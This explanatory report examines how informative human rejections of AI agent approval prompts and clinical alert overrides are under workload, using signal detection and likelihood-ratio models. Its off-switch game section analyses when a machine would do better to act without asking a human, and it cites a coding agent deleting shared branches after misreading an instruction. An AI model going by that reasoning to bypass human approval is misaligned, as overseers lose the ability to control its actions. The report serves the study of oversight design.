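# Whether Human Rejections of AI Agent Proposals Stay Informative Under Workload

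## What it means to reject an automated proposal

Many automated systems propose an action or recommendation that a person must accept or reject before it takes effect. Hospitals, software companies and government offices all use such systems, and the software usually logs the answers. Engineers, managers and regulators then tend to treat the logged rejections as evidence about the machine, reasoning that if a doctor or programmer rejected a proposal, something was presumably wrong with it. That inference is less reliable when the person paid little attention to the proposal, as busy people tend to do when they answer the same kind of question dozens of times a day.

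Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. Claude Code is an AI agent, a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps without a person spelling out each one. It lists the branches on the server that the whole team shares, selects some by name, and drafts a command to delete them. If the tool is in manual mode, the developer first sees an approval prompt, a message that shows the command, and must allow or deny it. The developer should probably deny it, since the request may have been meant only for the copies on one laptop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post of March 2026, lists the deletion of shared branches after a misread instruction among the company's own incidents.

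The approval prompt, though, shows the developer a command and not its effect on the files, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A request to run a setup script looks routine, and whoever approves it approves whatever the script contains. Claude Code showed these prompts by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to hand most of the decisions to an automated check on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Asking the user is still common elsewhere. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares commercial agents with the research literature, found that the commercial agents rely on the user's approval, and that the only alternative is often an automated reviewer over which the user has little or no control.

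Suppose a doctor starts to prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug for a patient who has a sore knee and takes a blood thinner. As the doctor enters the order, the electronic record system displays a drug-interaction alert, warning that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. The doctor clicks the alert away and the prescription goes through. In medicine, setting aside the system's recommendation and doing something else is called an override. The doctor may have already weighed the bleeding risk, or may have dismissed the alert because two more patients were waiting and it was the ninth that morning.

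In both cases, a machine makes a proposal, a person accepts or rejects it, and the proposal is good or bad regardless of the person's answer. A bad proposal from the agent is a command that the developer would refuse if they understood what it does. A bad proposal from the alert is advice to hold back that does not suit this patient, for instance because the doctor has already dealt with the risk. Rejecting the agent's command is the cautious answer because nothing changes, whereas rejecting the alert is often risky because the doctor's own order then goes ahead.

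Organisations want rejections for several reasons. A rejection can stop an action before it does harm, though it may stop only that attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that coding agents look for another path after a denial. A rejection can also correct the system. For example, Anthropic built a test set for its automated check partly from sessions in which employees had denied an action. Rejections also show that someone is in charge, which is why Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the role of preventing harm back to aviation, that of authorising consequential actions to autonomous weapons, and that of supplying training data to machine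 learning. If a developer denies a command without reading it, the command still does not run, but the denial adds noise to any training data that includes it and shows an auditor only that someone was present.

### Two default responses

People who don't examine a proposal still have to answer it, and they tend to give the default response, meaning whichever answer gets them back to work. For a developer facing an approval prompt, the default is "approve", because the agent then carries on with the task. For a doctor facing an alert, it is "dismiss", because the alert is blocking the order or the patient's record.

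The design of an alert often determines what a rejection means. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a Singapore hospital's alert about patients who had had a urinary catheter for a long time. A physician could order the catheter's removal, enter a reason for leaving it in, or press a dismiss button, which the hospital provided so that the alert would not hold up other work. A dismissed alert came back the next time that physician opened the record. The easiest response was therefore a rejection that might have meant only "not now".

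How to read a rejection depends mostly on this difference in defaults. A developer who stops paying attention approves most commands, including bad ones. Rejections become rare, but the few that remain come mostly from moments when the developer was paying attention. An inattentive doctor instead fills the log with rejections, and because the log records careless and considered ones the same way, each rejection is weaker evidence that the doctor evaluated the proposal.

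Baysari and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, think that doctors with more alerts than they can handle are unlikely to read them and judge them irrelevant before overriding them. Researchers had long assumed otherwise when they treated a high override rate as a sign of poor alerts. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly warns that approvals are weak evidence of trust because they may come from habit, fatigue or the pressure to deliver.

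People don't always follow these default tendencies. A developer who distrusts the agent may deny anything unfamiliar. Some of the users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* switched on a mode that allows every action, to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. After that, the log contains no answers from them, so researchers can then count rejections only from people who kept the prompts on.

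### Rates, load and a clash of terms

Two rates describe how well a person sorts proposals. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals they reject, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good proposals they reject. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, of which 10 are bad, and the developer rejects 8 of the bad ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. The catch rate is 80% and the false-rejection rate is 10%. The overall rejection rate, 17%, is by itself a poor measure of how well the developer sorted the commands, because a developer who rejected 17 at random would have the same rate and would catch, on average, fewer than 2 of the 10 bad ones. A rejection is evidence that a proposal is bad only to the extent that the catch rate exceeds the false-rejection rate.

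In signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling signals from noise, a "correct rejection" means answering "no signal" when there is none. Here the signal is a bad proposal, so a correct rejection would be the *approval* of a good proposal. The rest of this report does not use the phrase in that sense. "False alarm" is also ambiguous. In the theory it would mean rejecting a good proposal, but hospital staff use it for an alert that fires without good cause, which here counts as a bad proposal.

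"Load" can refer to workload, alert volume or repetition. Workload is the amount and difficulty of all the work a person must do in a given time, including responding to prompts. Alert volume is the number of alerts or prompts a person receives per hour, session or case. Repetition means seeing the same prompt again. A quiet clinic with badly tuned software has low workload and high alert volume, and an emergency department may have the reverse. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured amount of work, complexity and repetition separately using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. They measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits, and its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and how many illnesses the patients had. They measured repetition as the share of alerts that the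 same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. A study that combines workload, alert volume and repetition can show that busy people reject more or less often, but it cannot show which of the three explains the difference.

### Judgement, overload and habit

A hospital may find that its doctors override most of their alerts, or a software company may find that its developers approve nearly every command. Wang and colleagues list three reasons from the medical literature why doctors dismiss so many alerts: the alerts are irrelevant, the doctors are fatigued, or the doctors dismiss them by habit. With minor changes, these explanations also apply to how people respond to agents' proposals, and they lead to different predictions about what happens when workload rises.

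The judgement explanation is that people examine proposals and answer them on their merits. Doctors reject alerts because most are poor, and developers approve commands because most are fine. If this fully explains their responses, extra load changes neither the catch rate nor the false-rejection rate as long as the proposals stay the same. But alert volume often rises because someone has set the software to fire on weaker grounds, and then even a perfectly attentive doctor rejects a larger share. A rise in overrides alongside a rise in alerts is therefore not by itself a sign of fatigue.

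Overload means that a person has too much to take in and too little time to tell what is relevant. As load rises, the person examines a smaller share of the proposals and gives the default response to the rest, which is approval for developers and dismissal for doctors. The person increasingly treats good and bad proposals alike, so the catch rate and the false-rejection rate converge, towards zero for approval prompts and towards 100% for alerts. The effect should depend on the current load, so it should weaken when there is less work and be as strong for an alert introduced last week as for one that has been in use for years.

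Habit, by contrast, depends on past behavior. *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) describes a habit as a disposition to respond that familiar surroundings trigger automatically, because the person has responded that way there before. The response needs no intention and little conscious control. A doctor who has dismissed a certain yellow box two hundred times dismisses it on seeing the color. On this explanation, the response strengthens with each repetition even if workload never changes, persists when the doctor is not busy, and weakens when the box looks different.

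Across five studies, Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013), in *How Do People Adhere to Goals When Willpower Is Low?*, found that people whose self-control was depleted fell back on their habits, both helpful and harmful. Psychologists dispute whether willpower is a supply that runs down, so the mechanism is less certain than the pattern. If the pattern holds for prompts, workload pressure should push habitual dismissers towards dismissing and habitual readers towards reading, whereas the overload explanation predicts that everyone drifts to the default.

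The word "fatigue" can mean habit alone or cover overload as well. Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after much clicking, a description that fits overload and habit equally well. In medicine, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a declining response to one type of alert over repeated exposure, which leaves out overload. Ancker and colleagues separated "cognitive overload" from "desensitization" because the remedies differ. A hospital should cut uninformative alerts or lighten the work if doctors are overloaded, but retire an alert or change how it looks if they have grown used to it. Desensitization and habit differ slightly, since a desensitized person may fail to notice an alert while someone acting out of habit may notice it and dismiss it by reflex, but both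 grow with exposure and weaken with novelty.

A single rejection often has more than one of these explanations. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One recalled reading an alert the first time and from then on knowing that it was not relevant. The doctor had made a judgement once and then reused it by habit, which works well until the same heading appears above a warning that matters. Other doctors said that they recognised certain alerts at a glance and did not feel fatigued by them. Newton and colleagues conclude that overrides and response times cannot fully capture alert fatigue, because it is subjective, and they want researchers to ask clinicians as well.

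The same person can also behave differently with different proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Developers may be approving commands by reflex and reading plans properly, or plans may be more debatable than commands. The percentages fit both explanations equally well, and we can't tell which is right because nobody has established how many of the plans or commands were bad.

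### Automation bias and the older research

People also accept a machine's proposals because they trust it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, even against better information from elsewhere. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises earlier reviews which found that the bias grows with mental load and with the difficulty of checking the machine's work. A more accurate machine can make the bias worse, since people see less reason to check. For approval prompts, automation bias and the default response both lead to approval, so an unexamined "approve" may come from trust, tiredness or both. For medical alerts, the default response is to dismiss them, whereas automation bias would lead a doctor to obey too many, so reflexive dismissal must have some other cause.

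Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". They said false alarms commonly cause disuse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described the problem behind both failures. Engineers automate an industrial process because the machine controls it better than the operator does, and then they ask the operator to check the machine, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Making operators keep a written log did not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

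Bainbridge also observed that skills decay without use, so the operator who must step in is out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same happens to people who oversee AI agents for long periods. If they are right, a developer's catch rate can fall even if they read every prompt, because they no longer recognise bad commands. A lighter workload would not by itself restore that skill.

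## How much a rejection can tell, and how habit changes it

The catch rate is the probability that a developer rejects a bad command. Someone reading a log of rejections needs to know how likely it is that a rejected command was bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate this from the catch rate, but it also requires the share of all proposals that are bad.

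### From the rejection back to the proposal

Write P(bad | rejected) for the probability that a proposal is bad once a person has rejected it. Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | rejected) = P(rejected | bad) × P(bad) ÷ P(rejected)

and the same holds with "good" in place of "bad". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(rejected) and leaves odds:

P(bad | rejected) ÷ P(good | rejected) = [P(rejected | bad) ÷ P(rejected | good)] × [P(bad) ÷ P(good)]

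The factor in the first pair of brackets is the likelihood ratio of a rejection, which is the catch rate divided by the false-rejection rate. Multiplying the odds before a rejection by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the rejection provides no information about the proposal.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposals are bad, and that a reviewer rejects 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Of 10,000 proposals, 200 are bad and 9,800 are good, so the reviewer rejects 160 bad ones and 490 good ones. A rejected proposal therefore has just under a 25% chance of being bad. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so a rejection multiplies the odds that a proposal is bad by 16, but those odds start at only 2 to 98. Even this attentive and fairly skilled reviewer is wrong in about three rejections out of four, because good proposals are so common.

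The reviewer's rejection is stronger evidence than the blood sugar test for diabetes described in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019). That test has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the probability of disease from 10% to 57%. The probability that a rejected proposal is bad is lower than 57% because bad proposals in this example are rarer than diabetes in the paper's example.

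An approval also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of bad proposals the person approves divided by the share of good proposals they approve. Here it is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, so an approval lowers the probability that the proposal is bad from 2% to 0.43%.

### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two of the reasons catch rates can fall. In the theory, each proposal seems more or less suspicious to the person reviewing it. Bad proposals seem more suspicious on average, but the impressions scatter around each average, so some good proposals seem worse than some bad ones. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person can tell bad proposals from good ones. It is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations of the scatter. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the person starts to reject.

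If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, the two rates determine d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer above, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, about 2.5. The table shows what happens to that reviewer when the criterion moves and when sensitivity drops, still with 2% bad proposals.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Likelihood ratio | Share of rejected proposals that are bad |
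|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, d′ = 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 25% |
| Same d′, stricter criterion (needs more suspicion to reject) | 56% | 1% | 56 | 53% |
| Same d′, laxer criterion (needs less) | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 9% |
| d′ down to 1, false-rejection rate unchanged | 26% | 5% | 5.2 | 10% |

Both reviewers miss more bad proposals than before, but a rejection from the one with the stricter criterion has over three times as much weight as evidence as it did, while a rejection from the one who has lost sensitivity has about a third as much. Workload could plausibly cause either change. A developer in a hurry may refuse only the commands that look really alarming, or may become unable to tell which ones are alarming.

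*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this complaint about decades of research on vigilance, the sustained watch for rare events. Researchers recorded that people detected fewer targets over time and often attributed this to lost sensitivity, although a stricter criterion also lowers the detection rate. False alarms should distinguish the two explanations, since they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion becomes stricter. But in many vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms from the start, too few for a drop to show. Approval prompts have the same problem when developers hardly ever reject a good command.

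### What a default response does to each answer

A doctor who dismisses an alert by habit isn't applying any criterion. In a simple mixture model of this behavior, a person has probability h of giving the default response without examining the proposal. Otherwise they judge it as the reviewer above does, rejecting 80% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

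When the default is "approve", every rejection comes from a proposal that the person examined:

catch rate = (1 − h) × 0.80

false-rejection rate = (1 − h) × 0.05

The factor (1 − h) cancels in the likelihood ratio, which stays at 16 for any h below 1. Suppose h is 0.8, so the developer examines one command in five. Out of 10,000 commands, the developer now rejects 130 instead of 650, and 32 of the 130 are bad, the same 25% as before. But protection is much weaker, because the developer catches only 16% of the bad commands and lets 168 of the 200 through. Approvals also now carry almost no information, since 1.7% of approved commands are bad, against 2% of all commands.

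When the default is "dismiss", the unexamined proposals all land among the rejections:

catch rate = h + (1 − h) × 0.80

false-rejection rate = h + (1 − h) × 0.05

With h at 0.8, the person rejects 96% of bad proposals and 81% of good ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.19, so a rejection raises the probability that a proposal is bad from 2% to only 2.4%. The high catch rate is not very useful because the person rejects almost everything. Habit makes whichever answer is the default less informative, but it doesn't affect the other answer. Approvals here are still as informative as an attentive reviewer's, because the person only approves a proposal after examining it.

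| Share answered by default (h) | Default "approve": catch rate (likelihood ratio stays at 16) | Default "dismiss": likelihood ratio | Default "dismiss": share of rejected proposals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 16 | 25% |
| 5% | 76% | 8.3 | 14% |
| 20% | 64% | 3.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| 80% | 16% | 1.19 | 2.4% |

Under "dismiss", five reflexive dismissals in a hundred are enough to halve the likelihood ratio, because the attentive reviewer rejects so few good proposals that these careless rejections roughly double the number. Under "approve", five reflexive approvals in a hundred lower the catch rate by four percentage points but leave the likelihood ratio unchanged.

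The asymmetry is visible on a graph with the false-rejection rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis, where each reviewer is a point. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh show for diagnostic tests that the likelihood ratio of a positive result, here a rejection, is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point. Mixing in reflexive approvals moves the point along this line towards the origin, so the slope doesn't change. Reflexive dismissals instead pull it towards the opposite corner, where the person rejects everything and the slope is 1.

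Bad proposals usually make up much more than 2% of medical alerts, and this can hide the loss. Suppose 90% of a hospital's alerts give advice that does not suit the patient. If doctors dismiss 80% of all alerts by reflex, the likelihood ratio is still only 1.19, yet about 91% of the overridden alerts are bad. An auditor who finds that nine in ten overrides were justified has learned that the alerts are poor but little about the doctors' judgement, because 90% of overrides would be justified even if doctors chose them at random.

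The model also assumes that people are equally likely to skip good and bad proposals. This is often doubtful when the look of a prompt triggers the habit. If bad commands tend to look strange, the developer may examine half of them but still only a fifth of the good ones, and the likelihood ratio rises to 40. If they tend to look routine, like the setup script whose contents the prompt doesn't show, the developer may examine only a tenth of them, and the ratio falls to 8.

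### When people judge but judge worse

At an approval prompt, a rejection stays just as informative however many commands the developer approves without examining, provided they judge the rest as well as before. Tired developers may instead look at every command and take in less of each.

The last row of the first table describes that person. They never answer by default, but their d′ has dropped to 1. They catch 26% of the bad commands, and the likelihood ratio of a rejection is 5.2 instead of 16. If they also approve 80% of commands unread, they catch about 5% and the ratio stays at 5.2. A rejected command is then bad about 10% of the time, although the default is "approve" and rejections are rare. The loss of skill described by Bainbridge and by Mitchell and colleagues would have the same effect without any fatigue.

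Reviewers can put in effort and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that produced code, some of it with defects that caused no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied a good deal, seemingly because of task difficulty rather than fatigue. A log of these sessions would still show busy, engaged reviewers, and a model with h near zero would fit their behavior but would not measure how well they distinguished defective code from sound code.

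### Which data would tell the cases apart

A rejection rate alone doesn't show which of the cases above applies. If researchers know which proposals were bad, for instance because they planted them, they can calculate the catch rate and the false-rejection rate, and from these the likelihood ratio. That ratio shows how informative a rejection is at that moment, but not why the ratio has changed. Experiments on agents' approval prompts have begun to provide such ratios.

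The developer who approves 80% of commands unread has a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These give a d′ of 1.3, which looks like a severe loss of sensitivity from 2.5, but the developer's judgement is as good as ever when they do read a command. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain the general problem in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Guessed answers break the assumptions behind d′, and two observed rates are too few to estimate sensitivity, criterion, the frequency of lapses and the direction of guesses all at once.

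Their remedy is to vary how strong the signal is. Their participants saw four three-digit numbers at a time and had to report when the numbers seemed to come from a source with a higher average. Gyles and colleagues then fitted a model with the same structure as the mixture above:

P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ) ÷ τ) + φ × π

Here R is the average of the numbers on the screen, κ is the criterion, τ is the noise in the person's estimate of that average, and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative function. The lapse rate φ corresponds to h. The guess rate π is the chance of answering "yes" during a lapse. If "yes" means "reject", π is 0 for an "approve" default and 1 for a "dismiss" default.

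P(yes) plotted against signal strength is an S-shaped curve, and each cause of error changes a different part of it. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, poorer sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its ceiling or raise its floor. To distinguish these causes in approval prompts, the researcher would need to plant commands that range from harmless through doubtful to flagrantly harmful, such as one that wipes the shared server. A developer with poor discrimination still rejects the flagrant command but makes mistakes on the doubtful ones. A developer who approves 80% of prompts unread lets even the flagrant command through four times out of five. If a doctor dismisses 80% of alerts unread, the probability of dismissal never falls below 80%, even for advice that is plainly right.

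Response rates can also stay the same when the behavior behind them changes. Between the first and last four minutes of a twelve-minute watch, the participants lapsed more often and their estimates became less noisy, but the share of "yes" answers barely changed.

Harmless proposals that look alarming would help too, because they give people something to reject wrongly. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describes an experiment in which people watched for the names of four-legged creatures. For some participants, the experimenters mixed in names of other creatures as lures. When the experimenters analysed only the responses to targets and lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and only a stricter criterion remained. An agent's log rarely contains enough such near misses for the same analysis, so somebody would have to plant them.

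### A reviewer with a limited capacity

The mixture model treats h as fixed. In practice h may well depend on how many prompts the system sends, in which case whoever designs the system is partly choosing how attentive its reviewer will be. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for coding agents. A guard, which is a program that scores each proposed action for risk from 0 to 100, lets actions below a threshold run and escalates the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold escalates more actions. The person's reliability on the ℓ-th review is

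r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the person's capacity. Up to C reviews, the person catches every dangerous action. Each review after that takes two percentage points off the chance of catching one, until the chance reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 98% on the 26th review, 60% on the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 agent actions. A dangerous action gets through either because the guard never escalates it or because the person is past capacity and approves it. The table gives the escalation rate that lets the fewest dangerous actions through.

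| Capacity (reviews) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises with the escalation rate up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U. Turan says this shape is a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue and not a finding about real people. Escalating one more action gives the person a chance to catch it if it is dangerous. But past capacity, it also makes the person less reliable on the reviews that follow, with no benefit in return if the extra action is harmless. If r were constant, say 70% however long the queue, reliability would not fall and escalating everything would always be safest.

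Turan chose the slope and the floor without fitting them to data, so the model is not evidence that real reviewers tire in this way. The count of reviews never resets, so the simulated reviewer gets no benefit from a break. The reviewer also doesn't improve with practice, whereas the participants in the study by Gyles and colleagues partly did. Turan acknowledges that the model underestimates how much danger gets through because the reviewer starts out perfect.

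The best escalation rate also depends on the set of actions. Turan weighted the set towards hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous. In ordinary work most commands are harmless, so escalating everything would use far more of the person's capacity on reviewing harmless commands. The best rate would therefore probably be lower, provided that the guard can rank the actions reasonably well.

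In the mixture model's terms, the simulated reviewer has an "approve" default and an h that grows with the queue. Turan tracks only the dangerous actions that get past the reviewer and gives the reviewer no false-rejection rate, so the simulation can help show how much protection rejections provide, but not how informative each one is.

The same work raises a problem for both rates, which depend on agreement about which proposals are bad. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. They agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. These reviewers were simulated, but a real cautious reviewer would also seem to have a high false-rejection rate by a pragmatic colleague's standard. Some decisions logged as errors will therefore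 be disagreements about acceptable risk.

### When a machine has reason to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers the value of a rejection from the machine's side. It models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. Only the human knows U. The robot can act at once and obtain U, switch itself off and obtain 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

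Suppose the human's answer is unrelated to U, like a coin flip, and the robot gets permission with probability p. Waiting is then worth p times the average of U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off, so the robot has no reason to wait. If the human instead allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, because the human filters out the bad cases. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this advantage to the value of information in decision theory. On this account, the robot defers because a refusal is evidence about U.

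Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the human make errors at different rates for good and bad actions, which connects the game to the likelihood ratio. Asking replaces the loss from bad actions that the human catches with zero, and it gives up the gain from good actions that the human wrongly refuses. It follows from their expected values that asking beats acting at once only if

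catch rate ÷ false-rejection rate > (share good × average gain) ÷ (share bad × average loss)

If 2% of proposals are again bad, and a good action gains 1 while a bad one loses 10, the right-hand side is 0.98 ÷ 0.20, or 4.9. The attentive reviewer's ratio of 16 is well above this, and asking adds 0.111 per proposal. The tired judge's ratio of 5.2 is only just above it. The habitual dismisser's ratio of 1.19 is far below it, and a robot that maximized only the expected result would do better not to ask. If a bad action lost only 1, the right-hand side would be 49, and even the attentive reviewer would not be worth consulting.

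The developer who approves 80% of commands unread still has a ratio of 16, so asking is still worthwhile in principle. But the benefit falls to a fifth, 0.022 per proposal, and a small burden from each interruption would cancel it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error as noise. The human allows the action with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

so mistakes are most common when little is at stake. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the answer approaches a coin toss. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 10, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is about 8.4 at β = 0.5, 3.7 at β = 1 and 1.5 at β = 10. It drops below the required 4.9 somewhere between the first two values, and from there on the robot would do better to act without asking. This noise scatters refusals over good and bad actions alike, so it is closer to reflexive dismissal than to reflexive approval.

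When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if refusals were random. The robot gains from letting the human refuse only if the first term is larger, which requires an uncertain robot and a human whose answers depend on U. As an example of the opposite case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

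Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human who chooses more reliably than the toddler but still partly at random, as people may under time pressure. They find that the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is unsure what the human wants.

An attentive and rational human may not be enough either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that is about to run code to delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old version, where the wrong code would crash the computer, and to allow on the new one. The human therefore refuses code written for the old version where it works and allows it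 where it fails. The pair do better if the assistant runs that code without asking, with an average payoff of 1.75 instead of 1. A refusal is useful to the assistant only when it provides information the assistant doesn't already have.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a similar case in a warehouse. A robot detects that a shelf is about to give way, which the operator can't see. The operator believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard. With a gain of 430 if there is no hazard and a loss of 840 if there is one, the operator expects a net gain of 49 and would approve the robot's next move if asked. Asking would lower the payoff without changing the decision, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls.

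The failure disappears if the human and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because the question then serves as a warning. An agent that asks about every command can't warn the human this way.

All of these models describe an idealised machine that weighs whether to ask, whereas a coding agent in manual mode asks because its software makes it. The models are still relevant to what a system should do with a rejection it suspects is careless. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. But the robot does worse if it has the wrong model of what people care about or of how rational they are. The paper suggests that robots should use some judgement about when to obey but err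 on the side of obedience. On that view, an agent can have good reason to stop after a rejection even if the rejection gives no information about the proposal.

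## How override patterns are measured

The logs of agents and alert systems rarely show which proposals were bad, so researchers have mostly used what the software already records. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians. Twelve reported how many alerts fired and ten reported the override rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one of the 22 gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy, which describes the software's behavior rather than the doctors'.

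### The override rate

The override rate is the number of rejected proposals divided by the number shown. If every proposal gets an answer, the approval rate is one minus the override rate. Both are easy to compute and useful for spotting sudden changes. If doctors override an alert 60% of the time one week and 95% the week after a software update, someone should check the update.

Neither rate measures whether people answered well. The table describes two hypothetical cases with 1,000 proposals each. The inattentive reviewer is the developer from the mixture model, who judges commands well but examines only 15% of them.

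| | Excellent agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Bad proposals rejected | 18 | 24 |
| Good proposals rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 12% |
| False-rejection rate | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| Bad proposals approved | 2 | 176 |

Both logs show 30 rejections. An auditor who checked only those 30 would prefer the wrong reviewer, because 80% of the inattentive reviewer's rejections are correct, compared with 60% of the careful reviewer's. The poor agent proposes so many bad commands that even a reviewer who pays attention only occasionally catches some. The bad commands that the inattentive reviewer missed are among the approvals, which nobody has a reason to recheck.

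Medical overrides are even harder to interpret. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warn against equating overrides with fatigue or inattention, because the alert may have been a duplicate, come at the wrong moment, or concerned an exception the clinician already knew about. The override click also doesn't show what the clinician does next. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, cite field observations in which prescribers overrode an alert and then discussed its content with the patient.

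Researchers can track what happens to a prescription after an alert, rather than just whether the doctor dismissed the alert. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* describes a method that checks whether an alert later stops appearing, as it does once someone changes the order. Of 11,428 hospital alerts, 56% stopped appearing, ranging from 40% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for the elderly to 81% of drug-interaction warnings. The method detects cases where a doctor dismisses an alert but acts on it later. But an alert presumably also stops appearing when a course of treatment ends, so its absence doesn't prove that anyone took the advice.

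### Response time

Response time is the time between a prompt appearing and the person answering it. Medical researchers call it alert dwell time. The term seems to come from a study at an American children's hospital, which Baysari and colleagues cite for their definition. That study covered more than 100,000 alerts over three years and found a median of 8 seconds. Staff took 7 seconds on alerts that came up often and 11 seconds on alerts they saw only once.

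A very short response time can show that a doctor didn't read the whole alert. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word alert takes 15 seconds to read, so a doctor who dismisses it after one second can't have finished it. The dismissal may still be correct, because an expert often needs only the drug names. Long times are ambiguous too, because a doctor who is thinking and one who has answered the phone look the same in the log.

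Baysari and colleagues tested how exposure to alerts affects the time people spend on each one. They had 127 university students enter 60 medication orders in the training version of a real hospital prescribing system, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. All the students then entered the same 20 orders and saw the same 10 alerts. The 10% group spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each of these alerts, compared with 10.8 seconds for the 50% group and 10.2 seconds for the 80% group. But the groups answered 87%, 91% and 86% of the alerts correctly, with no significant difference, and the time a student spent on an alert did not predict whether the answer was correct.

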